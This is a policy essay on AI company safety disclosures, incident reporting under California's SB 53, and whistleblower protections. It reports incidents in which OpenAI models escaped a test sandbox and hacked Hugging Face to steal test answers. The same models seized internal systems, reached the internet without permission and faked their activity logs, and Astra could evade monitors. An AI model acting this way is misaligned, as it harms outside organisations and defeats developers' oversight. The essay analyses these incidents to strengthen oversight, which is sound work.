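This form lets readers see where to object. For instance, the second and third claims both depend partly on the same monitoring, although they look like separate protections. Both would weaken if the model could hide its actions from the monitors.

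In the AI Futures Project article that proposed a public board of capabilities, Kokotajlo also asked companies to publish a safety case, keep it up to date and invite public comment. Under his proposal, employees could criticise it on social media without anyone vetting their posts first. He worries about very small groups making very important decisions. Before the first atomic test, some Manhattan Project physicists feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. They did some calculations, argued about them and decided that it was safe. Kokotajlo expects AI companies to have equally important arguments, "only with fewer calculations and more speculation". He accepts that the same few people would still decide, but they would hear from more critics first.

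Employees and outsiders would catch different mistakes. An outside specialist might know that a test measures the wrong skill, while an employee might know that the team ran out of time and skipped half the test. It matters that the company doesn't vet employees' comments, because readers learn little from an employee's praise if the company would have blocked criticism. Employees would still need to keep some things secret, such as a working way to bypass the model's safeguards.

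A company can easily invite comments and then ignore them, as some of the medical journals ignored the *COMPare* team's letters. It should therefore publish its answers to the main objections and state what it changed. Similarly, when American regulators propose a rule, they are expected to respond to the significant points in the comments, though they don't answer every letter separately.

### Astra

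Even a company in a hurry can have time for public comment before it releases a model. OpenAI, for example, warned the public about its Astra model 27 days before releasing it.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability, and paused Astra work that didn't meet new security rules |
| 18 August | Announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run |
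| 28 August | Restarted a large training run |
| 1 September | Announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

Outsiders had raised the question before OpenAI did. Under the framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help, or invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models* (Nolan, 2026) reported that several experts said the models involved seemed to fit this definition. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed, but acknowledged that the phrase "of all severity levels" left room for dispute. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's specific questions about the rating.

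OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) states that Astra was not involved in the attack and that OpenAI had assessed earlier models as High. OpenAI published this notice within a day of concluding that Astra might be Critical, which is about as fast as disclosure can be.

OpenAI also published useful evidence. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them to take control of the computer running it. The *Safety overview* (2026), published at release, reported the unwelcome finding that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a dated change log, and one entry corrects results from a test that the company had set up wrongly.

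It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its framework. Once a model is Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), some training and testing of Astra continued under stricter controls while other work stopped. OpenAI could argue that it only suspected a Critical rating at that point, or that the stricter controls were the required safeguards.

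Outsiders can't easily test either argument, because the 2025 framework describes safeguards for High models but doesn't set a standard for Critical ones. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August, when Astra was already suspected of having reached it, OpenAI still described the update as something it would do.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for the previous model. OpenAI has other safeguards for the requests that get through. But it had not published a refusal rate that would count as good enough for release, so readers have to take its word that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Neither the 1 September announcement nor the safety overview names the person who decided to release Astra or reports whether any adviser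 disagreed.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

A company can also avoid a difficult decision by changing the framework. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

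Gallagher reports two explanations from people at Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, argued that the company couldn't bind itself alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, worried that it gave everyone involved a strong reason not to find dangerous abilities, because finding one would force the company to stop. He described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked such abilities, though he didn't believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions.

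His argument deserves to be taken seriously, because a strict rule may do less good than a looser one if it makes people dishonest about whether the rule applies. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) promised more transparency about its decisions, and the new policy requires risk reports, some with outside review. But outsiders lost the ability to point to a missing safeguard and ask why Anthropic hadn't paused, as they could have under the old policy. They now have to argue about whether its reasons for continuing are good enough.

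At least everyone could see the change, because Anthropic keeps a public list of the policy's versions, with marked copies that show what it altered. This is useful because the policy changes often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0.

The list would be even more useful alongside a dated list of decisions. Anthropic's employees began using Mythos Preview across the company on the same day that version 3.0 took effect. The timing isn't evidence that one caused the other, but it is an obvious thing to ask about. Outsiders couldn't ask until April, when they learned from the system card when company-wide use had begun.

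### Do published decisions teach companies to be vague?

The Midas Project was able to accuse OpenAI of breaking a rule because OpenAI had written a fairly specific one. Other companies may decide to write fewer specific rules to avoid similar accusations. If so, publishing safety decisions would gradually erode the standards that make those decisions useful to outsiders.

There is some evidence that this is happening. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher calls it "significantly thinner" than Anthropic's voluntary policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. In May 2026, OpenAI announced a separate document for legal requirements, the Frontier Governance Framework, and noted that some practices in its Preparedness Framework go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). Companies may end up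 putting their detailed promises in documents that nobody can enforce.

However, the clause in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute dates from April 2025, five months before California's governor signed SB 53, so fear of that law's penalties can't explain its wording. The framework had other unclear passages. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, said that the High threshold for hacking "sounds pretty vague" and that it was unclear how much assurance would suffice. Companies also write vague rules for ordinary reasons, such as haste or not knowing how to measure a danger.

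Publishing a decision can also clarify a vague rule. In February, OpenAI said publicly that autonomy was the trigger for the misalignment safeguards. When its models attacked Hugging Face over several days in July, Johnston used that interpretation against OpenAI, telling Nolan that the model involved "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asking where the safeguards were. By September, OpenAI was citing Astra's ability to act autonomously as one reason its framework required safeguards for internal use.

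Precise rules also have a weakness, because a company can meet them by training a model to do well on the test. Anyone could see that xAI's coding model had exceeded the 50% limit on lying. A later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. The company may have made the model slightly more honest because of the limit, or it may have trained the model to do well on that test. Outsiders would need results from a second honesty test to tell which.

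The objection is therefore a better argument against letting companies write all their own rules than against publishing decisions. Gallagher points to accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator supervises it. Ball takes the opposite view, that SB 53 may be better for not being prescriptive while AI is changing so quickly.

A law could meet most of Ball's concern by letting companies set their own thresholds but requiring them to write down, for each one, a test, a passing score, the safeguards required once it is reached and the person who decides. It could also require a company whose rule is ambiguous to follow the stricter reading until it publishes a clearer version. Under such a law, OpenAI could still have limited its misalignment safeguards to autonomous models, but it would have had to announce the limit before its employees began using GPT-5.3-Codex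 on a large scale.

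## Reporting incidents

A system card covers the dangers a company thought to test for, but incidents can reveal dangers that its tests missed. For example, Anthropic found no cause for alarm in its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, and the worst behaviour appeared only after employees began using the model.

News of one incident can also prompt other companies to look for the same fault. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. Anthropic then went through about 141,000 logs of its own tests and found three cases in which its models had got into real organisations' systems. Kyla Guru, a policy manager at Anthropic, described the search to California legislators on 10 August (hearing transcript, CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). If OpenAI had waited until its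 next scheduled report to disclose the break-in, Anthropic might have started looking weeks later.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

A critical safety incident is an event that the frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois require developers to report. The three laws define the term identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the Institute for Law and AI. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the definition has four categories:

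1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, becomes real and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

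Only the fourth category can apply before anyone has suffered harm. If a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody got hurt, the theft alone wouldn't be a critical safety incident. An earlier version of the bill was broader. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators limited some categories to incidents that result in harm, as one of several concessions to opponents. Arnold and Llerena object that a government would hear about mass deaths anyway, so a report afterwards adds little.

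Companies usually have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. California shortens its deadline to 24 hours if an event poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but only if the event already fits one of the four categories. Read literally, this clause would not require a company to warn anyone if it learned that a thief was about to use its stolen weights in an attack.

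The report can be short. SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. It doesn't require the cause, the name of the model or what the company has done to prevent a repeat. If the company learns more, it can amend the report but doesn't have to.

Members of the public can also report incidents, so the victim of an attack could file a report even if the developer didn't. However, the Office of Emergency Services has to review only the developers' reports. Neither kind of report is available through a records request. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* contrasts this with the state's data breach rule, which requires companies to reveal when they have been hacked.

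### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a popular site where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 the company announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described more than 17,000 recorded events and said the company had reported the attack to law enforcement but didn't know whose model was responsible. The company also warned other defenders that commercial AI models had refused to help analyse the attack, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face had instead used a model it could run on its own machines.

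Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attackers were two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. It had been testing their hacking ability with reduced safeguards, and they had broken into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) noted that the day before this announcement, OpenAI had described a separate incident, in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

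Hugging Face's notice helped establish the connection. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the models had stored elsewhere and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. If neither company had told anyone, each might have spent much longer investigating only its half of the attack.

On 28 July, OpenAI added to its statement that the unreleased model, which it had called "pre-release", was never meant for the public, and that the models had also used four accounts on other companies' services. OpenAI published a fuller account on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a separate technical report.

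The August account was much less flattering. In late May a team at OpenAI had seen models leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the hacking test, but those on call said there was no need to stop it. On 5 July staff found that models had taken over an internal system. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, and the models broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. In its first statement, OpenAI had credited its security team with discovering the activity and mentioned none of these earlier signs.

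Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar cases within days of OpenAI's first statement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to another incident, in which AI agents had hijacked a German website in May. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, described that incident as previously undisclosed.

OpenAI's disclosure was fast and eventually detailed. But journalists revealed the German case, which makes it hard to rely on companies' goodwill. KQED had pointed out in July that silence from other developers didn't mean nothing had happened to them, and Meta's disclosure soon confirmed this.

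### Was it a critical safety incident?

Nobody died or was injured in the Hugging Face breach, and the damage was far below a billion dollars, so only the fourth category could apply. Arnold and Llerena examine that category's elements one by one and conclude that it is uncertain whether the breach satisfies any of them.

The models got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which could count as deception. But they might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and in July outsiders couldn't tell whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The case for deception looks stronger now because, according to Mission Local, METR later found that the models had faked parts of their own activity logs.

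The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think this requirement is arguably met, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking on set tasks in a closed environment, not to see whether models would attack a real company. Their reading fits the text better, since the exclusion covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior". A company that tests one dangerous ability shouldn't get an exemption for every other danger the test reveals.

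Finally, the incident must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest element to satisfy. Better hacking ability makes a disaster more likely, but so do most improvements in AI, and a break-in with little financial damage is far less serious than mass injury.

The opposing argument is reasonable. OpenAI's models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of conduct in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The incident fell outside the definition only because the harm was too small. OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot" and evidence of what capable models can do without proper safeguards.

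The Office of Emergency Services took the narrower view. At the hearing on 10 August, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan asked Jonathan Snow, who leads the office's homeland security division, whether its portal had received any reports. He didn't answer directly, but said that OpenAI's case "did not meet the threshold". He had already acknowledged that the public knew about the recent incidents only because companies had volunteered the information.

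It was early to be so definite. At the same hearing, OpenAI's John Lindsay declined to classify the incident legally because the company was still investigating, and the technical report was 16 days away. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law wasn't meant to cover every security breach connected with an AI company. That is true, but by Snow's own account, this incident and those at Anthropic and Meta were the first publicly confirmed cases of their kind. A reporting law that leaves this one out misses the events officials most need to learn from.

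The uncertainty also makes developers less likely to report. The developer is the first to decide whether an event qualifies, and its lawyers can make a defensible argument against reporting based on any of the three elements.

### What the first statements left out

Even a reportable incident would have told officials little, given how short the report can be. Arnold and Llerena listed a dozen questions that OpenAI's July statement had left open, some of which came from the researcher Stephen Casper. OpenAI answered several of them in August:

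| Question | Published in July | Published on 26 August |
|---|---|---|
| Had there been similar incidents before? | Nothing about earlier signs | Signs in late May, late June and early July |
| How long did OpenAI take to notice? | No dates for the break-in | Eight days from the first break-in on 11 July to the alert on 19 July |
| How did the safeguards differ from those on public models? | Filters against hacking were off | Monitoring of the models' reasoning was off too, and the current system would have raised an alarm over a day before the break-in |
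| Did the test push models towards cheating? | The models were "hyperfocused" on finding a solution | OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and they rarely gave up |
| What must change before testing resumes? | Stricter controls, with few details | Monitoring of reasoning, and a pause if staff can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes |

These answers change how worrying the incident looks. In July, a reader could have thought it was an unexpected problem that OpenAI caught quickly. By late August, it looked more like a problem that several people had seen parts of but nobody had stopped.

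Outsiders still don't know why. In the technical report, OpenAI said that the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood the significance of the early signs, and that it was still reviewing its procedures. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published an independent report the same day. But they had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated the problem, and they studied only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that there was still "an open question of what OpenAI knew and when".

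### How to get earlier and better reports

Arnold and Llerena suggest lowering the threshold for reporting to cover events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced ability in a dangerous field such as hacking, or that reveal a failure of safety or security. Deception or loss of control would still be enough for a report but would no longer be required.

A lower reporting threshold could give officials too many trivial reports, depending on where legislators set it. Anthropic's search found three break-ins in about 141,000 test logs, or one in 47,000, so a duty to report each time a model enters somebody else's system without permission would produce few reports. Requiring companies to report every attempt inside their own networks could produce an enormous number, since OpenAI's investigators had billions of actions to review. For those attempts, a regular total with a few of the worst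 examples would probably be enough.

The bar for reporting should also depend less on the size of the model. Guru told legislators that one of the models in Anthropic's cases was not a frontier model, and SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with non-frontier models.

Reports before harm occurs would make the biggest difference, provided the deadline was short. Suppose the law had covered the earlier signs at OpenAI, and the clock had started on the day that staff first saw each one:

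| What OpenAI's staff found | Report due after 72 hours | Report due after 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: models reaching the internet without permission | 29 May | 10 June |
| 27 June: suspicious activity linked to the hacking test | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July: models in control of an internal system | 8 July | 20 July |
| 20 July: a link to the Hugging Face breach | 23 July | 4 August |

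Before the break-in began on 11 July, OpenAI would have had to file three reports under a 72-hour deadline, but only one under California's 15-day deadline. Under the California rule, the report on the June alert would have been due a day too late.

An early report wouldn't necessarily have prevented the breach, because the Office of Emergency Services couldn't have ordered OpenAI to stop the test. But it might have helped inside the company, because somebody senior would probably have read the facts before signing it, and the people with the power to stop the test hadn't understood those facts. For reports to help in this way, the legal deadline would have to run from when any responsible employee sees the problem. Otherwise a company could argue that it hadn't discovered an incident until its leaders knew.

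The law should also say explicitly that it covers models still in training. SB 53 doesn't limit its definition of an incident to released models, but it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A company could argue that a model halfway through training isn't covered yet. This gap matters because the signs in May came from training runs.

Asking for more detail sooner takes time from containing an incident, because the people who can explain it are usually busy containing it. Arnold and Llerena propose a simple notice first and a thorough report once the emergency is over or officials ask for one. OpenAI's disclosures roughly followed this pattern, though it had no legal duty to make them. It released its first statement a day after it made the connection to Hugging Face, and the technical report 36 days after that.

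A useful first notice could fit on a page. It would identify the model, describe what the model did and whom it affected, and state whether the activity had stopped. The full report, due perhaps 45 days later, would add the earliest warning sign anyone noticed, who received it, what they decided, which safeguards were off and what the company had changed. It should also correct any errors in the notice. The earliest warning sign is the most important item, because a company describing its own response has little reason to volunteer it.

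Arnold and Llerena want governments to be able to share these reports with other officials, with vulnerable companies and, where appropriate, with the public. Many of the best questions about the Hugging Face breach came from academics, online sceptics and employees of AI companies who were reading the public statements and would not have seen a confidential report. Details of an unfixed software flaw are a good reason to delay publishing part of a report, but not all of it.

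### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for legislation requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, a law it hadn't supported until after Governor Newsom signed it. The Next Web reports that no other major AI company had yet asked for changes.

OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. It defined these as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

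The word "could" is valuable because it would include some events before they cause harm. The rest of the definition is narrow. It would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but not the models gaining administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters on 19 July, because no other organisation's secrets were at stake. Yet a model that takes over its developer's systems may be a worse sign than one that steals test answers. The law would also need to require companies to report what their monitors find, since outsiders can't learn this from monitoring alone.

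Critics mostly questioned OpenAI's motives. Calvin found its professed support for SB 53 "a little funny", given how it had behaved while the bill was under debate, though he welcomed the specific request. He wrote that the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to many policymakers. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider offered a more cynical reading, in which OpenAI gets to advertise how good its unreleased models are at hacking and then takes credit for slowing them down.

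A more practical complaint is that the rules would protect OpenAI from competition. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company specialising in AI control systems, says that monitoring would raise costs for smaller developers and create a "moat" around established ones. He accepts that the protections might be necessary anyway. OpenAI had itself warned Newsom a year earlier that young companies often can't absorb the cost of compliance.

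His concern is a reason to write the rule carefully. Legislators could scale the monitoring to a model's capabilities and its freedom to act, instead of requiring every developer to copy OpenAI's system. But a break-in at a hospital does as much damage when the model comes from a small company, so small companies shouldn't be exempt from reporting one. The legislature had only days left in its session when OpenAI made the request, and any change to SB 53 now depends on bills such as the ASSURE Act.

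### Would companies stop looking?

A company that must report every problem it finds has a reason to look less hard. Holden Karnofsky had the same worry about Anthropic's old promise to pause. Anthropic might have searched its 141,000 logs less eagerly if it had had to report each discovery to the state and perhaps faced a lawsuit.

Voluntary disclosure has this problem too, and in one way it is worse because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. OpenAI published a long account of its own mistakes in August, and California's attorney general sued it over the breach in November. The suit may well be justified, but a rival with a similar undisclosed incident could conclude that silence is safer. A reporting duty that applied to both companies would reduce the advantage of keeping quiet.

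The present definition also gives companies a reason not to investigate thoroughly. An incident falls into the fourth category only if the model was deceptive, and a company usually has to study its records closely to find that out. A company that ends its investigation early can truthfully say that it found no deception.

The best answer is to require companies to look for incidents. Arnold and Llerena make the same case for risk assessments, because a company that must report the results but faces no minimum standard for the assessment gains by doing a poor one or none at all. OpenAI's proposal for compulsory monitoring would apply this principle to incidents. A company could still set its monitors to raise as few alarms as possible. The law would therefore also have to require it to keep the logs, so that an investigator could find what the monitors had missed.

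Arnold and Llerena would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that nobody suffers for uncovering a problem. That would work for minor faults and near misses, but not for the Hugging Face incident, where the company needed to know whose models had its credentials.

Fear of exposure gives companies some reason to be honest when a model attacks an outsider, because the victim may notice first, as Hugging Face did. If a model only deceives its developer or takes over the developer's own machines, there is no outside victim to report it, so a duty to look for incidents matters most in these cases.

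## Whistleblowing procedures and what should be published about them

When a model deceives its developer or takes over the developer's own machines, employees may be the only people who can tell anyone else. They can also reveal what a company left out of a document it published. In August 2026, OpenAI described several warning signs it had missed before its models broke into Hugging Face. In October, 20 House Democrats wrote to the company about another. They said that months before the break-in, two employees had told executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and the executives had answered that testing needed to be quick to keep releases on schedule. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that the lawmakers took this from The New York Times, and that OpenAI hadn't mentioned the employees' warnings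 in its 31 August reply to an earlier congressional letter.

If that account is right, executives heard a warning and chose to put the schedule first. Outsiders would judge that differently from OpenAI's explanation that the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood the early signs, which sounds like a failure of communication.

An employee with a concern like this can take it to a manager, an internal reporting channel, the board, a regulator or the press. How safe each option is depends on the employee's contract and on the law, and both have changed since 2024.

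### Non-disparagement terms and the Right to Warn letter

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused when he left that April. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts his stake at nearly $2 million, and *OpenAI Exodus*, a commentary on that spring's departures, puts it at 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported the terms. The agreement also barred people from disclosing its existence, so until then outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was silent because of a contract or because there was nothing to complain about.

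In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported, and asked the companies to make four promises:

1. They would not enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or retaliate against the critics.
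2. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. They would support a culture of open criticism.
4. They would not punish people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee gets to decide when the other processes have failed.

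CASMI's *The Open Letter*, a response from a research centre at Northwestern University, criticised the signatories for writing about legal agreements instead of warning people about bias, misinformation and loss of control. The disappointment is understandable, but people bound by confidentiality agreements can't easily describe what they saw, and Kokotajlo was still bound by one after giving up his shares. The signatories therefore had to argue first for the right to give details.

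### Dangers that break no law

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, such as an accountant who sees a company falsify its books. They may not protect a researcher who finds that a new model could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus, because in most of the United States no law prohibits companies from training such a model.

Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face break-in as an example. If an employee had seen the danger beforehand and warned a government agency, it is unclear whether the law would have protected that person from being fired. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees. Most states protect private employees only if they report a violation of the law, though New York's protection is broader.

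California's SB 53 narrows this gap in two ways. It protects some employees who report a very serious danger even if the company has broken no rule. It also requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so an employee who reports that the company skipped a test promised in its framework is reporting a violation of the law. California's older, more general whistleblower law can then apply as well. That law isn't limited to safety staff, and SB 53 expressly preserves it for other employees.

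A vague framework therefore weakens both employees' protection and the state's ability to sue. If a company has promised only to "consider" outside testing, an employee who sees that it does none has no violation to report.

### Following a concern through SB 53

Suppose a biologist who tests models at a large developer in California believes that a new model could help an amateur make a weapon that would kill hundreds of people. The company has kept every promise in its framework, so the biologist has a danger to report but no violation. The table shows how this concern would be handled under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

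| Step | Who receives it | Protection from retaliation | Where it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Someone with authority over the biologist | Yes | The manager disagrees and tells nobody |
| Anonymous channel | Whoever the company puts in charge of it | Yes, if that person has authority over the biologist or is a safety employee with power to investigate | The company investigates itself, with no deadline for finishing |
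| Board | Officers and directors, at least once a quarter | Continues from the earlier report | The board accepts the managers' answer |
| Regulator | The attorney general or a federal authority | Yes | Officials may have no rule to enforce |
| Press | Any journalist | None under SB 53 | A contract, or the fear of a lawsuit, keeps the biologist silent |

The anonymous channel is one of the law's better features. The company must update the person who made the report every month on the investigation's progress and the company's response. Each quarter, it must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. This makes it harder for senior managers to claim that nobody told them. But a concern could still take almost three months to reach the board, while only six weeks passed between Anthropic's first company-wide use of Mythos Preview and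 the model's announcement.

Anonymity is also hard to protect in a small team. If only four people have seen the results of a test, managers who read a report describing those results will know it came from one of the four.

Employees who want to warn officials may also struggle to tell which ones the law covers. The Office of Emergency Services, which collects incident reports and summaries of internal risk, isn't among the recipients that SB 53 lists for warnings about a danger. The biologist could lose the law's protection by taking the concern there, even though it seems the obvious place. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, adds that the text doesn't specify whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one, or whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. These mistakes are easy to fix, and they matter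 because a frightened employee will want a clear answer before sending anything.

If the attorney general receives the report, SB 53 doesn't let the office order changes to a model that breaks no rule. The office could try other laws, as it did when it sued OpenAI over public nuisance and unfair competition. It could also pass the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency. The public couldn't get the report through a records request.

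### Who SB 53 leaves out

The biologist's safety role matters because SB 53's special protections cover only a "covered employee", meaning one who is responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who saw the same results wouldn't qualify and would be protected only by the older law, which requires a violation.

Contractors don't qualify either. A California Legislature analysis lists their removal among the late changes to the bill. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, also blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility. Bommasani and colleagues, in their report for the state, had left open whether to cover contractors, since companies might need extra reporting channels for them. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders at AI companies, replies in *AI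 Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report* that European law already covers contractors, suppliers, shareholders and outside evaluators, and that companies there haven't been overwhelmed by reports. The cost of extra channels looks like a weak objection for firms this rich, particularly since some of the people who test their models work for other organizations.

The level of danger required is another obstacle. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe in a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, so the law's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage applies here too. Luskin considers this too high and expects companies' lawyers to fight over every phrase. The standard is slightly easier to meet than it looks, because the employee doesn't have to prove that the disaster would happen. But it still excludes many warnings, probably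 including one that a model could help criminals shut down a single hospital's computers.

### After a dismissal

An employee who sues for retaliation under SB 53 must first show that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons. Showing that the report contributed can be hard for the employee because the company holds the emails that show why managers acted. The AI Whistleblower Initiative prefers the European approach, in which the company must prove that it did not retaliate.

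Sayidali and colleagues describe a case that shows the difficulty. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that the decision had nothing to do with her concerns. She denies the allegation. Neither outsiders nor colleagues wondering whether to speak up can tell who is right.

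A judge can quickly order a company to stop retaliating while a case continues, and must consider whether refusing to do so would frighten other employees. The judge can also make the company pay a successful employee's legal fees. But SB 53 doesn't explicitly provide for back pay or damages, and Luskin notes that it permits agreements to settle disputes in private arbitration, where the public may never hear of them. The state's $1 million penalties don't apply to retaliation. The AI Whistleblower Initiative puts the maximum penalty under California's older law at $10,000 per employee for each violation, which is 0.5% of what Kokotajlo stood to lose.

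### The federal bill and the European channel

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would fix several of these problems. It would protect people throughout the industry who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. It would also override agreements that force disputes into arbitration. According to Luskin, the bill, unlike SB 53, sets out full remedies.

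Congress hadn't passed Grassley's bill by August 2026. If the current Congress ends on 3 January without passing it, he will have to introduce it again. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Great American AI Act, the draft that could override state AI laws, also includes whistleblower protections.

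Some people will object that "substantial and specific danger" is vague and could protect any employee who dislikes a product. Sayidali and colleagues answer that federal law has used the phrase for decades. That is somewhat reassuring, but courts have mostly applied it to government work, and the danger of a new AI model may be harder to judge. Even so, a vague standard is less likely to keep a reasonable employee from speaking up than one that requires estimating the number of casualties in advance.

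The EU's Whistleblowing Directive covers nearly anyone with a work connection to a company. Companies with at least 50 employees must run internal reporting channels, acknowledge a report within 7 days and give feedback within 3 months. The directive also protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent. SB 53 has no similar protection for going public, though it requires monthly updates, which is more often than the directive does.

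In November 2025 the European AI Office opened its own online channel for reports about the AI Act. People can submit reports and exchange messages with officials anonymously. Since 2 August 2026, the directive's protection from retaliation has applied to reports about breaches of the Act.

The directive covers breaches of EU law, but in practice it leaves a smaller gap than ordinary American law. The AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a company that ignores one may be in breach. The AI Office also supervises these models, so it is more likely than a general prosecutor's office to understand a technical report. But a researcher in San Francisco who reported to the AI Office would have trouble using the directive against an American employer in a California court.

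### What companies have published

In its July 2025 comparison of seven AI companies, the Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and had done so after the press exposed its non-disparagement terms. Outsiders couldn't check whether the other six had good policies.

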